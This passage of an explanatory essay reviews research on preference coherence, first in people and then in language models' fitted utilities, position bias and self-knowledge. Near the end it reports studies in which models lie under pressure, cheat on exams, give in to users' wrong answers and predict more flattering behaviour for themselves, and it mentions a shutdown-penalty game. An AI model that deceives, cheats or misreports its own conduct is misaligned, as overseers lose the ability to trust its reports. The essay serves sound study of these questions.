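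The observers' reports still matched the estimated weights less closely than people's own reports did. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower. People's own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for movies.

The comparison is fair as far as the choices go, but people know other things about themselves. A man who remembers hating a small apartment, or thinks of himself as someone who needs space, may report for that reason that size mattered to him. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because people with more experience of such choices weren't more accurate about themselves, and observers weren't more accurate about people of similar age and background. Both findings are only indirect evidence against this explanation.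 As Morris and colleagues acknowledge, a better test would change how people choose in a way they couldn't predict, and then check whether their reports changed to match. Plunkett and colleagues used a related idea when they adapted the design to language models, which they trained to give randomly chosen weights to the attributes of the options.

The task also made self-knowledge fairly easy. Every attribute appeared in a table, and people knew to pay attention to how they were choosing. They might know less about what sways them when they walk through a real house, or when the influence is one they would rather not admit, such as a bias against certain neighbors.

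The third shortcut can also produce circular preferences. Suppose someone cares equally about size, kitchen and quiet, and picks whichever home is better on more of them:

| Home | Size | Kitchen | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A beats B on size and kitchen, B beats C on size and quiet, and C beats A on kitchen and quiet. The person could still accurately report both the weights and the shortcut.

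### Correcting one's own choices

When Savage first saw Allais's problem, his choices violated independence. After thinking about it, he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error." If other people would do the same, their violations might be mistakes by their own standards.

Slovic and Tversky tested this in their 1974 study, using problems based on Allais's and on a similar puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg about unknown odds. They gave people arguments for and against Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence, and let them choose again. Few changed their answers. The study was small, with 29 participants and hypothetical choices, but Humphrey and Kruse got the same result in 2024 in an experiment that met modern standards.

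In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached a more favorable conclusion about the axioms. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules for choosing between lotteries, including transitivity and independence, with colored circles standing for the lotteries. For each rule, participants could endorse it by letting it make a later choice for them, or they could make that choice themselves. This decision could affect their pay. Participants then chose between actual lotteries that previous research had found likely to produce violations. When someone broke a rule they had endorsed, the screen showed the rule and the choices side by side, and they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

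Between 82% and 90% of people endorsed each rule. Only about 10% endorsed the opposite rules, such as one requiring anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer C to A, so people weren't just agreeing out of habit. Endorsing a rule didn't help people follow it. They broke rules 30% of the time when they had endorsed them and 24% of the time when they hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

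When they saw the conflict, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. In 37% they left the conflict as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes. But the results varied widely from rule to rule:

| Rule | What it requires | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the rule | Changed choices to fit the *opposite* rule |
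|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way each time | 13% | 79% | 43% (of 7 cases) |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the favorite of three when one of the others is removed | 19% | 78% | 14% (of 42) |
| Transitivity | As defined above | 17% | 66% | 0% (of 22) |
| Branch independence | Ignore a part that two lotteries share, whatever it is | 41% | 55% | 25% (of 8) |
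| Independence | As defined above | 47% | 34% | 24% (of 29) |
| Stochastic dominance | Take the lottery that is at least as likely to beat any given prize | 49% | 29% | 44% (of 16) |

The last column matters because some people may change their choices just to match whatever rule is on the screen. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data one axiom at a time. They found good evidence that people revise more often for the real rule than for its opposite, but only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For consistency and branch independence, the opposite rules produced so few conflicts that the data could hardly have shown a difference. The paper also reports a new experiment with 451 people, on irrelevant alternatives alone, which confirmed the original results but found smaller effects.

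Independence, the axiom that Allais attacked, also did badly when Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the study online with a larger sample of 500 people. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If people revised their choices because they understood the axiom, we would expect the better reasoners to favor it more.

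Bayle and colleagues suggest that people have trouble seeing how a rule about mixtures of lotteries applies to their choices. That would explain why stochastic dominance, though the most popular rule, was the one people were least likely to go back to following after they broke it.

### When people mean to break the rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, think the original design exaggerated the axioms' appeal. It set them against absurd opposites, and almost any sensible rule is attractive by comparison. It also let people revise only if they had endorsed a rule and then broken it, which left out those who had rejected the rule from the start.

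Herweg and colleagues dropped the opposite rules, called the axioms "choice assistants" and let everyone revise everything. They also showed what both lotteries would pay for each possible draw, so that people could see a reason to break a rule. Here is one of their choices:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

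Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only a 38% chance, so stochastic dominance requires choosing Lottery 1. But in the last column, anyone who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows they could have had €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might choose Lottery 2 deliberately. In an earlier experiment with smaller stakes, 42% of people chose Lottery 2.

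Among the 237 people in the main analysis, the most (83%) endorsed stochastic dominance and the fewest (40%) endorsed branch independence, while 68% endorsed transitivity. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and intentional if they ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of the violations that clearly fit either definition, about 70% were intentional. Mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common only for stochastic dominance.

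Almost half the participants could be classified individually. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke one only by mistake and 52% broke at least one intentionally. The other participants had mixed or contradictory patterns, such as correcting one violation and standing by another, so these percentages don't describe the whole group.

The regret example raises the same problem as Maurice's choice between Rome and the mountains. If getting nothing is worse for someone when they could have had €30, then for them it is a different outcome from just getting nothing, and Lottery 2 may not be dominated. Some people in the intentional group might therefore have coherent preferences over outcomes that the experimenters didn't describe fully enough.

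### What a revision proves

A person who changes a choice after seeing the rule shows that they would now rather choose differently, given this information. This is better evidence about their preferences than an experimenter's opinion that they made a mistake, but it doesn't show that they had the revised preference all along. They may have formed it on the spot, or used the rule to settle a difficult choice. One participant told Nielsen and Rehbeck that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported switching them all to what the rule would pick. This participant may have been correcting errors, but could equally have had a preferential gap and been glad of any way to decide.

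Leaving a choice unchanged is just as ambiguous. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at their last. That difference could be chance, but in a version with more conflicts to review, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, which looks like fatigue. The intentional violations in Herweg and colleagues' study are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who rejects an axiom at the start, breaks it and then changes nothing may have thought about the axiom and still disagree with it, or may not have understood the explanation and wanted to finish.

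Correcting one violation of coherence can create another. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and fixes the cycle by deciding that they prefer A to C. If they also prefer C to D and D to A, the correction creates a new cycle of A, C and D. Nielsen and Rehbeck listed the conflicts before the revisions began, so participants never saw any new ones that their corrections caused.

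## How coherent language models' choices are

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on budget choices. They found its decisions more coherent than those of human subjects, according to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and GARP tests with two goods are fairly easy to pass. Later studies use thousands of choices between much more varied options.

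### From choices to a utility function

Experimenters usually show the model two options and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". They put each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't make its answers consistent by looking back at earlier ones. Then they fit a random utility model to the answers. One common version, the Bradley–Terry model, is the formula given earlier, in which the odds depend only on the difference between two utilities. The Thurstonian model instead gives each option a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ²:

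P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If A's mean is higher by 1, the model picks A 84% of the time when both variances are 0.5 and 69% of the time when both are 2.

Some set of utilities will always fit the answers best, even if the answers are random. Experimenters therefore hold back some pairs and measure how often the fitted utilities correctly predict the model's choices on them, called the *held-out accuracy*. They also sample sets of three options and count how many form a cycle.

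### Coherence and scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this procedure to 23 models, all released by the end of 2024. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair they tested, they asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, ten times with the outcomes in each order. There are 124,750 possible pairs, and they used about 9,000 to fit the utilities. For fitting, they concentrated on pairs that looked close in utility and on outcomes they had rarely compared, but they picked the held-out pairs at random.

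| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers that went to the more popular option | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Sampled triples that formed a cycle | About 33% | About 2.5% |

Coherence rose with capability. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Across models, these scores correlated at 0.76 with held-out accuracy, 0.87 with decisiveness (the first row of the table) and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate. Mazeika and colleagues say that cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. This is hard to reconcile with their figure for GPT-4o, one of the most capable models they tested, which is about 2.5% if they used base-10 logarithms, as in their graph.

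The three correlations are less independent than they look. In the earlier example, an agent with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 gave circular answers 13% of the time when the noise τ was 1. Halving the noise lowers the rate to 3%, though the agent still ranks the options the same way. A model that answers more decisively therefore usually produces fewer cycles and is easier to predict, even if its ranking is no better organized.

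Random answers are also a weak standard of comparison. Many of the held-out pairs must have been easy, since a model that only sorts good news from bad will reliably reject the asteroid. The results show that large models' choices aren't arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence about whether a single utility function explains the difficult ones.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict an outcome's utility from the internal activity of some open-weight models as they processed its description. The probes were close to chance for a model with 1 billion parameters but nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. The larger model's activity therefore carries information about how it will rank an outcome. But a probe can't show that the model uses this information to choose, and it may partly be detecting how pleasant the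 description sounds.

### Lotteries, plans and delays

Avoiding cycles is only part of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value a lottery at its expected utility, which is the average utility of its prizes weighted by probability. If $100 has a utility of 0.4 and $0 has a utility of −1, a lottery with a 50% chance of each should have a utility of −0.3. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with this average. The average gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.87, but it didn't disappear.

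The result was similar but weaker (−0.68) when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 should be the average of the utilities of each possible Democratic candidate winning, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is to win.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem uses choices between gambles to set the scale of utility, but Mazeika and colleagues get their scale from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. An agent could satisfy all four axioms and still fail their test, because its errors in choosing might not follow the same scale. A small average error on the test also doesn't show that an agent satisfies the independence axiom. The agent could have small errors on most lotteries and still make the Allais choices, which depend on a small difference in value between two particular gambles.

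A third test used 20 short stories in which one situation leads to another. In one of them, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. Working hard should therefore have a value closer to that of promotion than not working hard does. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better (the correlation between model size and error was −0.56). The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made promotion less likely after hard work.

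Their results on delayed rewards suggest the opposite. They offered models $1,000 now or another amount after 1 to 60 months, and worked out how much each model discounted the future. More capable models came closer to a *hyperbolic* curve, which is also typical of people. One such curve divides a reward's value by 1 + 0.1n after n months. On this curve, $1,000 today beats $1,080 next month, which is worth $982 now. But $1,080 in 61 months, worth $152 now, beats $1,000 in 60 months, worth $143. An agent that preferred the later $1,080 would switch to the $1,000 five years on if it still discounted this way.

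None of this violates the four axioms at a single moment, but an agent that keeps reversing its plans can lose money. An agent that discounts exponentially, reducing a reward's value by the same percentage for each month of delay, would never reverse its choice in this way. Mazeika and colleagues found no sign that larger models come closer to exponential discounting.

### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

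Many models have a position bias. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model does this when it is indifferent but forced to choose. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders counts "always A" as an even split, which made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models.

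The example shows that GPT-4o has a preference when the difference is large enough. But the better fit is not strong evidence that answering "A" is a way of expressing indifference. We would see the same improvement if position added a fixed bonus to whichever option comes first, even if the model wasn't expressing anything. The bonus would decide the choice whenever two options are close, and averaging the orders would remove most of its effect.

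A large bonus for the first position can also hide a real preference. Suppose A is better than B by 1, the first position is worth 3, and τ = 1. The model picks A 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference, but without the bonus the model would pick A 73% of the time.

The example also doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Telling them apart would take a slight improvement, such as raising the money to $3,100, because an increase of $7,000 could settle the choice in either case. Larger models' decisiveness is also weak evidence of growing completeness, though Mazeika and colleagues interpret it that way, because a forced choice can hide a gap.

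### What the fitted utilities describe

Superficial changes to the questions have little effect on the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions in seven languages, with typos, with different wordings and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B". They also placed the questions after long stretches of programming work. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. This answers the objection that the results depend on one particular prompt, at least for these two models. Even with a high correlation across 500 outcomes, two versions could still rank many pairs of similarly valued outcomes in opposite orders.

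Changing the role a model plays has a much larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce very different rankings, and a utility function fitted to its ordinary answers may describe the assistant character its developers trained it to play. That would still be worth knowing, since most users deal with this character.

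The most widely quotable result is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of saving different numbers of people in each country and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, then N₁ lives in one are as good as N₂ in the other when

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

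A ratio of ten requires b₂ − b₁ to be about 2.3a, which is also the utility added by a tenfold increase in the number of lives. If the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, a is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces an enormous exchange rate. The figure describes a pattern in GPT-4o's choices, but it could come from insensitivity to the number of people as much as from a strong preference about where they live.

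Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts don't specify the starting state of the world. A model whose answers assume that doctors have already cured cancer may assign little value to news of a cure, so utilities from different models are not fully comparable. The researchers also note that some moral views are awkward to express as utilities, such as a rule that forbids an act whatever its consequences.

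### Choosing a task and then doing it

All these choices were hypothetical. In 2025 Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck tested trade-offs with an artificial game. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a model tries to earn points but receives a penalty, such as shutdown, if it earns the maximum. Wang and colleagues used real-world tasks instead, and required models to start on whichever task they picked.

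The 20 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 12 on a capability index from the company Artificial Analysis, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both score 57. Each model chose one item from each of 900 pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, and 720 pairs of work tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic professional assignments.

Many preferences were strong. The typical model would pick its favorite category over its least favorite 97% of the time. In nearly every model, the most popular category was "leisure" questions, which a language model wrote by working backward from essays the tested models had produced when free to write about anything. The models tended to avoid recommending products, making ethical judgments and answering questions where the truth would be unwelcome. Their preference for shorter versions of a task was stronger for tedious tasks, such as sorting words,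 than for creative ones.

Models agreed more in how they ranked categories of questions than in how they ranked sectors of the economy. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the median pair of models scored 0.79 for questions and 0.53 for sectors. Some pairs showed almost no agreement on sectors.

More capable models had fewer cycles on the Quora questions (r = −0.67) and stronger preferences (r = 0.51). Six other measures of capability, including a model's release date, also correlated negatively with the number of cycles (r between −0.64 and −0.82). But the leisure questions probably reduced the number of cycles. Of the 120 triples in each group of ten questions, 36 include a leisure question. If a model always picks that question over the other two, the three can't form a cycle.

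### Is position bias a form of incoherence?

Wang and colleagues removed position bias when they measured how strong the preferences were, but left it in when they counted cycles. The bias was very large in some models. The table converts it into odds, which show how much more often a model picks its favored position when two options are equally good.

| Model | Capability index | Quora questions | Work tasks |
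|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 1.5 to 1 for the second | 11 to 1 for the first |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 16 to 1 for the first | 257 to 1 for the first |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16 | 9 to 1 for the second | About even |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 5 to 1 for the second | 40 to 1 for the second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 5 to 1 for the second | 3 to 1 for the first |
| GPT 5.4 | 57 | 1.4 to 1 for the second | 1.6 to 1 for the second |
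| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 1.4 to 1 for the second | 1.1 to 1 for the first |

The direction of the bias can vary within a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the question listed second but the work task listed first. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions may make the bias worse.

Without the models that favored one position by about 3 to 1 or more, the correlation between capability and cycles on Quora questions weakened to −0.60 (p = 0.02) with 14 models. The correlation using only the models' ranks weakened to −0.43 and was no longer significant. On work tasks, the correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.42) with the 13 remaining models.

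Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the unfiltered results more representative. They think choices that form a cycle are incoherent whether the cause is position bias or inconsistent utilities. This is reasonable if we want to know whether we can rely on a model's choices, since someone who controls the order of the options could exploit a strong position bias, whatever the model would prefer without it.

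The unfiltered correlation is less convincing as evidence that more capable models have more transitive preferences among tasks. A model that always picked the first option would form cycles in about a quarter of triples if the researchers ordered each pair at random. Those cycles wouldn't reflect circular preferences, because the model would be ignoring the tasks. The correlation may therefore show mainly that more capable models read both options before choosing.

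The filtered result doesn't rule out the link on work tasks, because with 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with anything from about −0.70 to 0.35. Leaving models out also removed much of the variation the researchers wanted to explain. A better test would present each pair to the model in both orders and average the results before counting cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

Reasoning before answering may explain part of the pattern. Models that could reason first had an average bias equal to odds of less than 2 to 1 on both sets. For models that answered directly, the average was almost 4 to 1 on the Quora questions and 11 to 1 on work tasks. All six models left out of the Quora analysis answered directly, as did six of the seven left out of the work-task analysis. The excluded models included fairly capable ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Testing the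 same model with and without reasoning would give the clearest evidence, since the two groups also differ in other ways.

Some developers also test which tasks their models prefer. Anthropic included such tests in the system cards (reports published with a new model) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. According to Wang and colleagues, the tests involve real choices but cover only five features of a task: how helpful, harmful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it involves. They also cover only Anthropic's models, so they can't show whether coherence rises with capability across developers.

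### Preferences read from token probabilities

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on a narrower problem, choosing between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Each model had to answer with a single token, so it could not reason first. The researchers read the open-weight models' scores for each answer directly and estimated the other models' scores from their choices.

The models did almost perfectly on three tests. They ranked the investments transitively, preferred higher returns and lower risk, and responded smoothly to small changes in either. They did worst on two others:

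- *Reflexivity*, as Buchanan and Foster use the term, requires a model to be equally likely to pick either of two identical options. Moving an option to another place on the list could change its score.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third becomes available. Adding an investment that was clearly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

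Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model ranks options fairly consistently but that the strength of its preferences varies, and that this variation affects its choices only when two options are close. This fits the idea that an option's position adds a bonus to its score. In Wang and colleagues' work tasks, the bonus was sometimes large enough to outweigh substantial preferences.

The near-perfect transitivity was easier to achieve because the investments differed only in expected return and risk. A model that subtracts some penalty for risk from the expected return will rank them all without a cycle. It has no such formula for choosing between a kayak and a fall in global poverty. According to Wang and colleagues, a study by Yamin and colleagues found that models' preferences were only moderately coherent.

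All 12 models were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so the choice of model could affect which investments a customer ends up with. These differences are compatible with coherence, just as two coherent people can buy different insurance.

### Preferences that follow the prompt

Reusens and colleagues had models book hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in price and six other features, such as the view and the floor. The researchers used 240 choices to estimate how much each model would pay for each feature. They obtained estimates for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but dropped four smaller models, which tended to pick the first room regardless of what it offered. Some of these smaller models' choices also implied that they preferred to pay more. The published estimates therefore describe only the models whose choices were sensible enough to measure.

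The three remaining models were generally willing to pay more than the hotel guests in an earlier study. They would pay even more if the prompt described a business traveler or showed that the user had picked expensive rooms before, and less if it described a student on a budget. These differences are compatible with coherent preferences, because an assistant should spend a student's money differently from a company's. But they mean that the estimates describe what the model does for a particular user, and when the prompt doesn't describe the user, the model may be guessing.

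Some shifts in models' choices are harder to defend. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange at one to one. In one version, the prompt said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with even odds of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency people reportedly preferred. The effect weakened as the sure amount fell from 10 to 8 to 5, so the amount given up also affected their choices.

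People might have had a good reason for liking Tenits, so it could be reasonable for a model to favor them too. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore ran a second version, in which people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would do the same, so this choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits themselves. The models still favored the currency that people had chosen.

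In another experiment, the researchers showed the models papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. One paper estimated that people give losses almost twice the weight of gains, while another estimated only 1.07 times. The models' loss aversion tended to follow the estimate in the paper they had read, even though the papers described loss aversion as a bias. But the prompt had told the models to use only the information provided, so those that followed the paper's estimate may just have been following instructions.

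The currency experiments are better evidence of mimicry because they included no such instruction. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that models pick up biases from their training data in the same way, but their experiments changed only the prompt. Copying doesn't have to make a model incoherent, since a utility function could describe a model that always valued Tenits slightly more than Tanas. But the preference reversed when the prompt said that people chose Tanas, so no single ranking of the two currencies fits both sets of choices.

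## Whether language models describe their own preferences accurately

Nobody knows the true preferences of a released language model, so researchers have to estimate them from its choices before they can check its self-descriptions. Yamin and colleagues did this for medical diagnosis, where a model's preferences consist largely of how much more weight it gives to missing an illness than to raising a false alarm. They tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies.

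### From diagnoses to costs

The method has five steps:

1. The model reads a description of a patient and gives the probability that the patient has the condition.
2. Separately, it reads the same description and answers whether it can make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If it answers that it can't, this counts as deferring.
3. The researchers find the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explain the decisions, given the probabilities. They use a random utility model.
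4. They work out the cheapest decision for each patient under those costs and count how often the model made it. This percentage is the consistency score.
5. They ask the model for the costs, and score its decisions against its answer in the same way.

Suppose for simplicity that the model can't defer. A false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs r, and the patient is ill with probability p. Diagnosing the illness has an expected cost of 1 − p, and not diagnosing it has an expected cost of p × r. The model should therefore diagnose when

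p > 1 / (1 + r)

If missing an illness is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, a model should flag any patient whose probability of illness is above 20%. If the ratio is 10, the threshold should be about 9%. A model that decides by the first ratio and reports the second has described itself wrongly, but its report mispredicts its decisions only for patients whose probability of illness is between 9% and 20%. If one patient in ten falls in that range, the reported ratio still predicts 90% of the decisions.

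Decisions can be much more sensitive to the reported cost of deferring. With a ratio of 4 and a deferral cost of 0.5, the model should defer whenever the probability is between 12.5% and 50%. If it reports that deferring costs as much as a false alarm, which is 1, it should never defer, because diagnosing everyone would never cost more.

### How well the reported costs fit

| Model | Reported costs, in general | Reported costs, for the specific patient | Estimated costs |
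|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

Each figure is the share of decisions that the costs predict. Guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time, so the costs that GPT-5 reported at minimal reasoning did worse than chance. All four models tended to rate a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Both versions of GPT-5 also overstated the cost of deferring.

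Llama 4 Scout has the smallest gap between reported and estimated costs, but its reports look relatively good because no set of costs that the researchers estimated explains its decisions well. The small gap is therefore not a sign of self-knowledge.

The results also depend on the task. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5's reported costs predicted 82% of its decisions about heart disease, and the estimated costs predicted 84%. For diabetes, the reported costs predicted only 40% of its decisions, while the estimated costs predicted 80%. At minimal effort, the reported costs predicted none of its diabetes decisions and the estimated costs predicted 99%, probably because GPT-5 nearly always deferred but reported costs under which deferring is never worthwhile. An agent that gives almost the same answer every time is very easy to fit, so the 99% is weak evidence of coherence.

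In three of the 16 combinations of model and task, the general reports predicted decisions slightly better than the estimated costs did. This is possible because the estimated costs are the ones that make the whole set of decisions most probable, and those aren't always the ones that predict the most decisions correctly.

### What the models were describing

The general version of the question in the last step told the model that it was helping to design a system for diagnosis and asked how much each kind of error *should* count relative to the other. That is not quite a request for a self-description. A doctor could sincerely answer that a missed illness should count ten times as much as a false alarm, and still decide as though it counted four times as much, so the answer would accurately describe the doctor's standards but not the doctor's choices.

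The two questions about deferring also differ. In the cost question, deferring means sending the patient for further testing, whereas the decision question is only about whether the model can decide. A model might answer "no" because it judges that it lacks information, without weighing the cost of a test.

The models also did not apply the same costs in every prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added each model's own probability to the decision prompt, the estimated costs predicted between 85% and 100% of its decisions. But the models deferred less, which changed the estimated costs, so no single report of a model's costs could have matched its decisions both with and without the probability.

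Some models may also have trouble acting on the costs they endorse. In another test, the researchers put a set of costs in the prompt and re-estimated the model's costs from its decisions. The estimates usually moved toward the costs in the prompt, but they moved away from them in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and 25% at minimal effort.

The estimates assume that the models report their probabilities accurately. Random errors made little difference, and averaging five answers instead of using one changed the estimated ratios by less than 2%. A systematic error would matter more. Suppose a model reports 20% for patients whom it treats as having a 10% chance of illness. If it starts diagnosing illness at a reported 20%, its estimated ratio would be 4 when its true ratio was 9.

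These problems make it hard to tell whether poor self-knowledge explains the gap. They matter less to a hospital that wants to know how a model will trade off errors. This evidence suggests that the hospital should test the model's decisions rather than rely on its advice about how to weigh those errors.

### Knowing oneself or knowing AI

A model's report about itself may be accurate without containing anything specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this by asking 12 model configurations to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. One measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. Others measured how often a model lies under pressure, cheats on an exam or breaks an airline's rules. These rates don't measure preferences, since a model that gives in to a user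 may not prefer to do so. But the study includes comparisons that most work on preferences lacks.

Its main measure is the correlation between predicted and actual rates across situations. A model that gives the same prediction for every situation scores zero. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject. It did abandon some, and the average behavior of *other* models predicted fairly well which subjects it would do this in most often (a correlation of 0.37).

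| What the predictor sees | The model's report about itself | The model's report about AI systems in general | Somebody else's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28 (an outside analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' reports about themselves) |

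More information improved the predictions, but the models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Claude Sonnet 4, the language model used as the analyst, made better predictions than they did from the same record. The models also did no better with their own record than with another model's.

The figure of 0.35 somewhat overstates how informative other models' reports are, because averaging many reports cancels out some of their errors. A fairer comparison uses a single model's predictions about itself, which correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior.

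The reports may still contain a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how other models behaved, the predictions models made from the exact questions still correlated with their own behavior at 0.12. This came mainly from the tests of demographic bias and of giving in to users, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that part of it could reflect a good reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge. In other tests, models had hardly any distinctive behavior to predict. On academic questions, for instance, they mostly found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model.

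The models made more favorable predictions about themselves than about AI systems in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On academic questions, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

The larger models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for the larger models than for the smaller ones (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. Some of the larger models never misbehaved in certain tests, so there were no differences between situations for them to predict.

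### Ratings that match choices

The results in *Motivation in Large Language Models* look more favorable. Five older models rated how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, from planning a vacation to counting to a billion, on a scale up to 100. The ratings were fairly stable when the models were asked a second time, with an average correlation of 0.88. In separate sessions, each model chose one task from each of 1,500 random pairs. The prompt told it to do the task it picked, but the researchers stopped the output as soon as it had chosen.

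| Model | Pairs in which it chose the higher-rated task | Average lead of the chosen task | Change in the odds of choosing a task for a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 14 points | × 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 16 points | × 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 10 points | × 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 11 points | × 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 8 points | × 3.6 |

The last column converts the study's regression results into odds. The link was statistically clear in every model but varied a lot in strength. A 10-point lead made GPT-4o mini much more likely to choose a task but barely affected Llama 3.1 8B's choices.

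GPT-4o mini seems to do no better than chance in the first column, but it has the strongest link in the last. Tied ratings could explain this. If a model gives many tasks the same rating, many pairs have no higher-rated task to choose, and counting those pairs as misses lowers the percentage.

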